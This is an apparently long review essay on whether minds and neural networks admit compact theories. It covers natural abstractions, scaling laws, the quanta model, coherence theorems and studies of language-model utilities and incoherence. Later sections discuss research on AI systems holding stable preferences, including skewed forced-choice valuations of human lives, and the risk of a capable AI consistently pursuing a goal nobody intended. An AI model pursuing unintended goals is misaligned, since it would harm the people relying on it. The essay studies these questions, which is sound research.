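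This partly answers Jenner and colleagues, who had complained that the mathematics of natural abstractions lumped all the redundant information together. But it also has the familiar weakness of requiring redundancy, because any single observation in a perfect condensation must reveal every concept that contributes to it.

Some data have no good condensation. Suppose two people each flip a fair coin, and a lamp lights up if the results match. Any two of these three facts determine the third, but one alone gives no information about either of the others. If each fact has its own one-page notebook, a visitor who asks about all three gets three pages when two would be enough. The desk could drop the lamp's notebook and have the clerk work out the lamp from the two coins, but then a visitor who asks only about the lamp gets two pages when one would be enough. Dropping either coin's notebook instead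 creates the same problem for visitors who ask only about that coin. No arrangement is best for every visitor, and nothing in the data makes one of the three facts less basic than the others.

Demski also points out that condensation ignores how much computation an answer takes and that its rules for fetching notebooks are somewhat artificial. For instance, if visitors could ask only one question at a time, it would be best to compress each answer separately, and there would be no reason to share anything between them.

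In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) acknowledges that the theory needs more realistic examples. In the best-developed example, each observation is the total of a few rolls of hidden loaded dice. Ordinary scenes are harder because the strongest theorems work only when one concept covers much more of the scene than the other. For example, it is natural to have concepts of both a tree and its branches, but a large branch is a sizeable part of its tree.

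Eisenstat also discusses a random walk, in which a marker moves one step left or right at each tick. One analyst might summarise a walk of 100 ticks by the marker's positions at ticks 25, 50 and 75, and another by its positions at ticks 22, 47 and 70. Both choices work about equally well. Each of the first analyst's variables can be estimated from a few of the second's, but the two sets don't match one to one. The analysts understand the same walk and could explain it to each other, although they don't share a single set of concepts. If much of the world is like this, natural concepts will be less discrete than the hypothesis requires.

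### Natural or merely convergent?

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay of May 2026, proposes the weaker claim that concepts converge when learners have similar data, pressures and designs. It draws an analogy with the evolution of body shape. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very similar shapes despite their different ancestry, because all of them had to swim fast through water. But all three also inherited a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look completely different.

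Every mind has limited resources, so it benefits from compact descriptions. Describing an apple atom by atom takes something like 10²⁵ numbers, while treating it as a single object often takes only a few, such as its position and momentum. For this reason, according to the essay, even aliens would probably have concepts of objects, causes and arithmetic, but they would probably share concepts such as chairs and promises only if they studied humans.

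The essay's main evidence comes from image classifiers. An ordinary classifier agrees with people about photographs of apples, but a pattern of faint noise added to a photograph can make it confident that the apple is a toaster. The classifier's concept of an apple therefore matches the human one on ordinary photographs and differs elsewhere. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once and required consistent answers across them. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For example, an image of an elephant had to become green and spiky before a classifier would label it a dinosaur.

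The essay concludes that human-like visual concepts depend on both the learner's design and the data. This is good evidence against the idea that any successful learner will find them. The conclusion also fits the theory of natural latents better than the essay suggests. An apple is visible at every resolution, but blurring removes most faint noise, so Fort's method in effect rewards the network for using information that is redundant across resolutions. Redundancy seems to be a good guide to which concepts people share, even though ordinary training doesn't reliably produce those concepts.

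One defender of natural abstractions replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use few resources, apply to all agents, and that agents with different senses should still learn many of the same concepts. The same defender doubted that "good", as humans understand it, is one of them. That concept is a particular concern in the essay, because if a language model's idea of goodness matches the human one only in familiar situations, the difference may not show until somebody relies on it in an unfamiliar one.

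Most existing evidence can't distinguish between the two hypotheses, because researchers have mainly compared networks that have similar designs and learn from human data. The weaker hypothesis is therefore safer to believe. Finding the same concepts in learners with very different designs, senses and goals would support the stronger one.

### What a theory of concepts would explain

Mediation and redundancy each take one line to define, so a successful theory of concepts could be compact. But like the similarity formula of Huh and colleagues, it would not include the concepts themselves, and the list of those might be very long.

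The theory would also leave out how a mind finds its concepts. Searching directly for redundant information is infeasible, because even for 100 small patches of wood in a chair, with only ten possible states each, a full table of probabilities would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Brains and networks must use some method that takes far less computation, and an account of that method would be a theory of learning.

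Wentworth's hypothesis, if true, would also not explain how a mind uses its concepts. Two chess players can have the same concepts of a pin and a fork but differ enormously in strength. A mind with ten thousand natural concepts and a separate heuristic for using each of them would fit the hypothesis, but it would also closely resemble what Minsky described.

The theory could still make explanations of trained networks much shorter. Someone who finds that a group of neurons tracks temperature can report this in a word, because the listener already has the concept. If the group tracks an arbitrary mixture of temperature and speed, they have to define the mixture, and a network full of alien concepts would need a long definition for each. Wentworth also hopes that interpretability researchers could use a theory of concepts to decide what to look for inside a network, namely structures that match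 real ones outside it. Jenner and colleagues agree that this match is essential but think that researchers already look for it, by working out how a network transforms inputs that people understand. Wentworth replies that this has worked mainly for small, simple circuits, such as edge detectors, and stops working as the circuits grow.

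## Can learning be simple when what is learned is not?

Many people who expect a compact theory of intelligence would concede that nobody will ever summarise what a mind contains. They expect the theory to describe the procedure that turns experience into knowledge. If they are right, a procedure that can be described on one page could produce a mind with ten thousand unrelated heuristics.

### A hundred lines of code

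Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Training then sets millions of weights. Students can learn in a course what the code does, but even someone who can inspect every weight can't say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is that the weights store facts about a complicated world. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows a comparable set for Go. A few rules help a great deal, but the rest still matter, and instruction books have largely failed to capture them. Everyday knowledge is similar. Most adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song is about red ones. They know as much about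 roughly 30,000 other kinds of object, and nobody could derive these facts from a principle.

As evidence, Lillicrap and Kording mention that networks that classify a standard collection of photographs could not readily be shrunk below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. That is still too many to read. That limit reflects the methods of 2019, so it doesn't rule out a shorter description. They allow that someone may yet invent an "intermediate language" in which people could write such a network directly.

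Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of brains. The human genome holds at most 6 billion bits, which limits how complicated the inborn part of a brain can be. That limit is loose, since 6 billion bits would fill about 250,000 pages, but much of the genome is repetitive or has nothing to do with the brain. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anything could summarize the contents of a brain as usefully as temperature summarizes a gas. Atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, but each neuron may be unique and carry traces of events since birth. They therefore advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

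Ierusalem and Senin (2019), in *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, replied that understanding the code is different from understanding the network. Programmers can usually explain what will go wrong if they make a mistake in ordinary code, but often can't if the mistake is in a network's architecture. The objection is fair, because a compact theory has to predict something, and a reader can't predict from the 100 lines of code how well the network will perform or what it will learn without running them as an experiment.

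### The bitter lesson

Engineers have their own reasons to focus on the learner. Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* and concluded that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. The program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

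Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He argued that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and should build in only the methods that can discover such things. His position combines the scruffies' view of what a mind contains with something close to the neats' hopes for how it learns.

The history shows that the simple accounts people wrote by hand did worse than what networks learned. This is good evidence about how to build AI systems, but it doesn't establish that what networks learn is irredeemably complex. A network can learn a simple account that its designers never thought of, as the small network that adds with five dials did.

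The learner may also need more than a general method and a large computer. Sutton acknowledges that vision networks have convolution and certain invariances built in. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) accepts that scale is necessary but argues that it can't explain recent progress by itself. If many of the other ingredients are separate engineering discoveries, a full description of the learner will be longer than the one-line learning rule suggests. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* agrees with Sutton but favours specialised systems, because engineers may need to know less and less about a subject to build a system that specialises in it.

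### Does the cortex have one way of learning?

If the brain had a single, fairly simple way of learning, that would support Byrnes's view that people could understand the algorithm a newborn starts with. The best-known evidence concerns the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which handles sight, hearing, planning and much else. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex consists of columns of cells that all process information in the same way, and that its areas differ because they receive different inputs. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the idea, quotes his remark that "there is nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex". Part of the evidence was a count that found about 110 neurons in a cylinder 30 micrometres wide almost anywhere in the cortex.

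Later findings have been less tidy. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* notes that the same cylinder holds about 270 neurons in the main visual area of primates. The branches through which certain neurons receive signals are also small and simple there, but larger and more complicated in areas further forward. The paper concludes that recent work has not supported uniformity.

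Other neuroscientists still defend a weaker claim, that one basic wiring pattern recurs throughout the cortex. *The fractal brain* describes a circuit that appears to be common to sensory, motor and other areas in mammals. But *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* explains that the standard diagram of this circuit comes from the visual cortex of cats, and leaves open whether it applies to other species. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* covers only the sensory areas, because there is evidence that the frontal cortex performs different computations. This is a large omission for a theory of intelligence, since the frontal cortex is important for planning.

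Anatomy can't show whether brain areas share a learning rule, because two areas with the same number of cells might learn by different rules, and two that look different might use the same rule with different settings.

The cortex is also only part of the brain. *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?* (Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield, 2020) describes the brain as a patchwork of structures with their own cell types and circuits. It criticises the proposal that neuroscientists should specify only an architecture, a learning rule and a training goal, and let the rest emerge. It argues that this would give researchers little guidance about which designs to try, and would discard decades of detailed work on particular systems, such as those that control birdsong and eye movements. That work also counts against Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism, because it explains some of what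 brains do without first explaining how they learned it.

Saxe and colleagues add that the resemblance between brains and trained networks is weaker than it seems. The best image classifiers accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in the responses of neurons in a visual area of the monkey brain, but much worse classifiers accounted for only 5 per cent less.

### A mechanics of learning

A theory of the learner has to do more than list the learner's ingredients. Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory is emerging for neural networks. They give five lines of evidence: cases that theorists can solve exactly, limits that make large networks easier to analyse, simple empirical laws, a growing understanding of the settings that engineers choose, and behaviour that recurs across different systems.

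Theorists can solve the deep linear network exactly, at least from certain starting weights. It is an ordinary network without the non-linear step, so it can compute only very simple functions, but it still learns in distinct stages. It learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest. Saxe and colleagues describe one that learns the properties of plants and animals. Like children, it separates plants from animals before it separates roses from daisies. It also makes temporary mistakes, like a child's belief that worms have bones, because it learns what most animals have in common before it learns the exceptions.

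Limits help because a very large system can be easier to describe than a small one. If theorists let the number of neurons in each layer grow without bound, they can follow the whole population instead of individual neurons. This approach revealed two ways of learning. In the "lazy" regime, each weight barely moves, but the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In the "rich" regime, the network's features change to suit the task. Smaller networks behave similarly. In one experiment with 200 neurons, a large multiplier on the output (30) produced lazy learning. With a small multiplier (0.1), the neurons lined up with the features the researchers had built into the task.

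The work on engineers' settings has had the most practical success. The best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider, so engineers would have to search for it again at every size, which is very expensive for the largest models. Theorists worked out how to adjust the starting weights and learning rates with width so that features keep changing at a useful pace. With these adjustments, the best learning rate stays nearly constant, so engineers can find it on a small network and reuse it on a big one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at realistic sizes.

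Theorists also have a good account of what the learning rate does. Consider a single weight w with a loss of ½ × s × w², where s measures how sharply the loss curves. One step of gradient descent gives

new w = (1 − ηs) × old w

If η is 0.1 and s is 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w jumps back and forth across the minimum but gets closer each time. If s is 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, and the jumps keep growing. The boundary between these two cases is s = 2/η, which is 20 here.

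In real networks, the sharpest curvature typically rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays near that value. The jumps push the network towards flatter regions, which stops them from growing. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues showed that, once the jumps are averaged out, gradient descent closely follows a smooth downhill flow with an added penalty on curvature. This flow predicts the whole course of training for realistic networks, and the same approach works for several other learning rules. However, the result assumes that every step uses all the training data. Engineers normally use a small random batch instead, and theorists have only partly extended the result to that case.

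Image generators, which turn random noise into pictures, are the clearest example of recurring behaviour. Generators with very different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same noise. This is a more direct sign of convergence than the disputed similarity scores between vision and language networks.

### Scaling laws and the replies to sceptics

The best-known empirical laws are scaling laws. Within a family of networks, the loss falls as a power of the number of weights, the amount of data or the computing power. One widely cited study of language models found an exponent of 0.076 for the number of weights. In small and large models alike, ten times as many weights therefore reduce the loss by about 16 per cent, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many weights.

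Researchers still have to measure the exponent. Simon and colleagues say that no framework can reliably predict it across realistic settings, though recent work has made some progress. They regard such a prediction as a decisive test for any theory of scaling. The exponent probably depends mainly on the data, but the architecture and the learning rule may affect it too. The predictability of loss encourages them to expect a simple explanation, but nobody can derive the law yet.

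Sceptics ask why a theory should appear now, after decades of trying. Simon and colleagues reply that many of the phenomena worth explaining are recent, that experiments on networks are cheap and quick, and that far more people now work on the problem. Sceptics also object that language models are much too complicated. Simon and colleagues answer that theories of small pieces are already useful, and the method for transferring learning rates is evidence for this.

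They also considered whether AI will understand itself before people do. In April 2026 they thought it unlikely that AI working in isolation would suddenly solve the theory of deep learning. That answer is less reassuring now, given the theorems AI systems have proved since. They also answered that people who have to oversee AI systems will want a theory they can read, whether people or AI discover it, and this answer is more durable.

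### What does it mean to prefer simple functions?

A large network could fit its training examples in countless ways, and most of them would fail on new examples. Training usually finds one that works, and the common explanation is that training favours simple functions. Deep linear networks support this explanation, since they learn a few strong patterns before the weaker ones. Ordinary networks often learn simpler functions before more complicated ones too. In simplified settings, theorists have shown that small starting weights, extra layers and a penalty on large weights strengthen this tendency.

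Researchers do not agree on what "simple" means. It could mean low Kolmogorov complexity, a small circuit for computing the function, or small weights, and these criteria can conflict. For example, "multiply by 1,000,000" is quicker to write down than "multiply by 0.5718293" but needs larger weights.

Kolmogorov complexity can't fully capture the kind of simplicity that networks prefer, because a network trained on the output of a good pseudorandom generator would not discover the short program behind it. Simon and colleagues say that theorists have characterised this preference precisely only in very specific settings, and they list the general question as open. Until someone answers it, researchers risk calling a function simple merely because networks learn it, in which case they couldn't use the preference for simplicity to predict what the next network will learn.

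### A short law for a long list

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation of scaling laws in which a short law describes how a network learns a long list of separate things. (Michaud is also one of Simon's co-authors.) The paper assumes that predicting text requires many distinct skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first.

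They also assume that the frequencies follow a power law. The k-th most common skill is useful in a fraction of predictions proportional to

1 / k^(1 + a)

A network that has learned the first n skills still does badly whenever it needs one of the others. Its excess loss, meaning the loss above what it would have with every skill, is therefore proportional to the combined frequency of all the skills after the n-th. Adding those up gives approximately

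excess loss ∝ n^(−a)

If a is 0.5, a network needs four times as many skills to halve its excess loss:

| Skills learned | Predictions that need a missing skill |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6% |
| 400 | 3.8% |
| 1,600 | 1.9% |
| 6,400 | 1.0% |

If every skill takes up the same number of weights, halving the excess loss also takes four times as many weights. It takes eight times as much data, because a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill, and the 400th skill appears one-eighth as often as the 100th. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses this reasoning to explain why the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available. Repeating text doesn't supply new examples of rare skills.

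Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial task made of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a network had to determine whether a string of 100 bits had an odd number of 1s in three particular places. Some puzzles came up much more often than others. The networks learned most puzzles rather suddenly, and they generally learned the common ones first. The total loss still fell smoothly, because it averaged over hundreds of these jumps.

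The evidence from language models is much weaker. Across six models in the Pythia family, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, though a seventh, larger model did not fit the trend. If a is 0.083, the frequencies of the skills should fall off with an exponent of 1.083. The team tested this by taking 10,000 predictions from the smallest model and grouping those that would change its weights in similar ways, assuming these used the same skill. Some groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, but the team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result fits the predicted 1.083 but also many other values.

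Most individual predictions also improved gradually over several model sizes. These predictions may depend on many skills at once, or learning may not come in separate pieces. Michaud and colleagues assume that it does, and say this is probably their riskiest assumption.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which some skills start to develop only after others are complete. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) likewise cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, so frequency alone can't determine the order of learning.

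Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* explains scaling without ranking skills by frequency. In this account, a language model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Doubling the width halves the part of the loss that comes from this interference. More layers help mainly by averaging out errors. Very different accounts of what happens inside a network can therefore lead to similar scaling curves, so a curve alone is poor evidence for any of them.

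### Can a theory of learning predict goals and concepts?

Michaud and colleagues write that if the quanta model is right, "understanding a network reduces to enumerating its quanta". They compare their picture to Minsky's idea of a mind made of many simple agents. Their law would stay the same if every skill were replaced by another used equally often, so it doesn't limit how long or disorderly the list of skills can be. Sutton could be right about the contents of minds while Simon and colleagues are right about learning.

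This makes the reply a good defence of one kind of compact theory, but it limits what that theory can do. Suppose two companies train identical networks on text that is nearly identical, except that in a few thousand stories, characters who make mistakes admit them in the first company's versions and hide them in the second's. The two loss curves might be almost indistinguishable, yet the networks could learn different habits about admitting mistakes, so someone who could predict both curves perfectly would still not know which network to trust.

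Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They write that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and that it is further from the study of a model's personality and goals than mechanistic interpretability is. They hope to help indirectly, for example by working out when features correspond to directions in a network's activations, as many interpretability methods assume.

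A theory of learning can sometimes predict concepts, though. In the deep linear network, the mathematics predicts the order in which the network learns to tell plants and animals apart, and some of the mistakes it makes on the way. This is possible because the theorists know exactly how the properties in the data are related. Nobody has a comparable description of internet text. Simon and colleagues agree that they need a theory of data as well as of learning, and Lillicrap and Kording would expect much of the data to have no short description.

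A theory might still answer narrower questions without describing all the data. When two goals or concepts fit the training examples equally well, the learner's biases help determine which one it acquires, so a precise definition of "simple" might make the outcome predictable. The starting weights can also matter. Saxe and colleagues report that deep linear networks that start with small weights develop internal representations that reflect similarities in the data, while those that start with large weights also learn to behave correctly but develop idiosyncratic representations. Theorists have worked out this effect of the starting weights only for very simple networks, and have no comparable result about the goals of a language model.

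## Can a messy system still follow a simple theory of behaviour?

A theory of behaviour can leave out how a system works inside, as a gas law leaves out individual molecules. A passenger who knows that a taxi driver is heading for the airport can predict that the driver will look for another route if a bridge is closed, without knowing anything about the driver's neurons. So even a language model whose neurons follow thousands of narrow rules might have a compact theory, one that describes its beliefs and preferences instead of its circuits.

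### Expected utility

The best-known candidate is expected utility theory. It gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and values a gamble by averaging the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

U(gamble) = Σ P(outcome) × U(outcome)

Suppose a woman's utilities are 10 for a sunny day at the beach, 4 for a day at home and 0 for a wet day at the beach. If the chance of sun is 60 per cent, the trip is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is more than 4, so she goes. If the chance is below 40 per cent, she stays at home, and we can predict her choice for any other forecast from the same three utilities.

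John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this formula exactly when they meet four conditions. Completeness means the agent either prefers one of any two gambles or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. Independence means mixing the same third option into two gambles doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Continuity means that if the agent ranks Y between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. The agent's choices can fit the formula even if it never calculates anything.

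### Must capable agents be coherent?

Many AI safety researchers have argued that capable agents will come to fit the formula because other agents could exploit them if they did not. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a pound for each improvement. If it starts with C, a trader can sell it B, then A, then C again, leaving it three pounds poorer with nothing gained.

The essay *There are no coherence theorems* objects that no theorem supports the general conclusion. Exploitation does not appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. "Dutch book" arguments show that people with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that are certain to lose money overall, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

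Completeness is the hardest condition to justify. A man might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and his long-lost wedding album, and still have none if someone adds a dollar to the egg. He can't be indifferent, because then he would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. His preferences have a gap, so no utility function represents them. A trader could try to exploit this by offering him the album for his egg and dollar, and then the egg alone for the album. But he can protect himself by never choosing anything worse than an option he has already turned down. The essay argues that this policy never makes him act against his preferences, provided his strict preferences are transitive and he can foresee the trades and his own later choices. *Let's look for coherence theorems* restates the original claim precisely and proves that it is false in general.

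Utility functions can also fit too easily because, as the safety researcher Shah pointed out, any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches on the floor maximises the function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments still give a reason to expect advanced AI to become more goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* offers the more practical test of whether it is a good idea to model the system as a maximiser.

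Description length makes this test more exact. The twitching robot's utility function is as long as a recording of its twitches, so it explains nothing, while the beachgoer's utility function is only three numbers and predicts their choice under any forecast. A compact theory of behaviour needs utility functions like the beachgoer's, and coherence arguments don't guarantee that capable systems have them.

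### Competence requires a model of the world

One theorem connects competence with beliefs without assuming that the agent is rational. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

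The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent sees the current state in full, has at least two possible actions and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal and picks actions. A goal may be a chain of up to n steps, or a choice between chains, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, the recovered estimate of P is then wrong by at most

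√[ 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If an agent comes within 10 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, and the true probability is 50 per cent, the estimate is off by at most 7.5 percentage points.

The proof relies on giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot is about to push a sticky door 100 times. It can aim for the door to open more than r times or at most r times, and its first move shows which goal it has picked. If it switches goals as r rises past about 70, it is acting as if the door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. A robot whose choices did not reflect the real probability would often aim for the less likely result, so it couldn't be competent across all these goals.

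The theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices by such an agent need not reveal anything about the probabilities. The networks that failed to track the whole Othello board only had to predict the next legal move, so their failure doesn't conflict with the theorem.

The team trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to pursue longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to environments the agent can only partly observe.

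This is a real regularity because it holds whatever the agent's architecture or training, but it does not make the agent's model short. Even the small experimental environment has 2,000 possible transitions (20 × 5 × 20), and a model of a complicated world may be as long as that world requires. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't establish that an agent uses its model to plan. And because someone else supplies the goals, the theorem doesn't show whether the agent has stable preferences of its own.

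Some evidence suggests that even recent language models have inconsistent beliefs. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) compared GPT-6.1's and Grok 4.7's estimates for areas of different sizes with US census figures. Estimates for small areas should add up to the estimate for the larger area that contains them, as the census figures do. The models' estimates failed to add up by 12 to 19 per cent in single runs, and random variation between runs was too small to explain the mismatch in their averaged answers.

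### Do language models have utility functions?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utilities in the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average μ with a spread σ, so that

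P(model picks x over y) = Φ[ (μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²) ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model picks the better outcome about 76 per cent of the time. There are 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes, so 1,000 fitted numbers summarise more than a hundred times as many comparisons.

The fit improved steadily as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25 per cent for random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles as the expected utility formula requires. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models picked their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

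These models only had to state a preference. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 newer models start work on whichever task they chose. When the tasks were questions from Quora, cycles again became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. The correlation was −0.60 without models that strongly favoured the first or second option regardless of content. With tasks from various occupations, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

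*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports an even shorter description in a narrow setting. It summarises each model's preferences with a single number for risk aversion, based on the model's choices between investments with different expected returns and risks. The paper concludes that the results broadly support treating language models as agents with stable preferences.

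But forced choices can make preferences look firmer than they are. GPT-4o's answers to Mazeika's team implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues later added a neutral option to similar comparisons, and GPT-4o chose it every time, as *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) points out. A model that has to name a country may be responding to weak cues, such as associations with the country's name. Its forced choices may be predictable, but they would be a poor guide to what it does when it has other options.

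A single ranking with random noise also fails to explain the choices of many smaller models. If a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, the usual theories of noisy choice imply that it picks A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found violations of this rule in seven models, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

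Several consistent rankings can combine to produce such a cycle. Suppose a model follows each of these rankings a third of the time:

| Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings often predicted choices better than a single ranking. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of almost five. A theory with five rankings is five times as long as one with a single ranking, but it can still be much shorter than a list of choices.

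A more serious problem for the theory is that preferences fitted to one kind of question may not carry over to another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested six models in three domains and found that different types of query persistently implied different utilities. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether utilities predict effort. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted further choices with 94 per cent accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won.

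Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred work done for a high-ranked outcome to work done for a low-ranked one only 51.2 per cent of the time, close to chance. Urging the models to work hard produced the better text 76.8 per cent of the time. The models may not have treated the sponsor as real, but the stakes had some effect, because their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman's result is evidence against using these utilities as a general theory of what the models will do, though it doesn't rule out stable preferences.

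### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, meaning that their behaviour is harder to describe as pursuing a single goal. He tested this "hot mess" hypothesis with an informal survey of colleagues and friends in machine learning and neuroscience. Five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent.

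The survey is weak evidence because the sample was tiny and the people who ranked coherence often disagreed with one another. They may also have found clever behaviour harder to interpret. A crow's actions might look less coherent than a sea anemone's because people understand fewer of the crow's reasons.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that included Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They asked models the same questions many times and split their errors into two parts:

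error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose two robots should stop at a line, and each makes two attempts:

| | Stopping points | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 3 cm and 5 cm past | 4 cm past | 16 | 1 | 17 | 6% |
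| Robot B | 3 cm short and 5 cm past | 1 cm past | 1 | 16 | 17 | 94% |

Both robots have the same average squared error, but A behaves as if it were aiming at the wrong place and B as if it could not control its brakes. Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence, and they used a version based on probabilities for multiple-choice questions. A powerful AI that resembled A might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, while the failures of one that resembled B would be more like industrial accidents.

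The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, but difficulty did not fully explain the rise. When the team compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long attempts had similar accuracy but higher error-incoherence.

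Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The team also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks seemed to learn the goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance, as expected from theory, but an agent acting in the real world often can't undo an action and try again.

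### Does the measure reward being wrong?

Graham and colleagues objected that error-incoherence can rise simply because a model improves. They used the original team's code to score some invented sets of nine answers:

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8, all the same | 0.125 |
| 3 | 3 of one kind and 3 of another | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the worst possible score, 1, while one that usually gives the same wrong answer does well. Across a set of questions, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to each question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model answers one question correctly eight times out of nine and gives the same wrong answer to another all nine times. Its score is 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1. A larger model that does equally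 well on the first question and always gets the second right scores 1 ÷ 1, or 1. The larger model makes a tenth as many errors and contradicts itself no more often, but its score is ten times as high.

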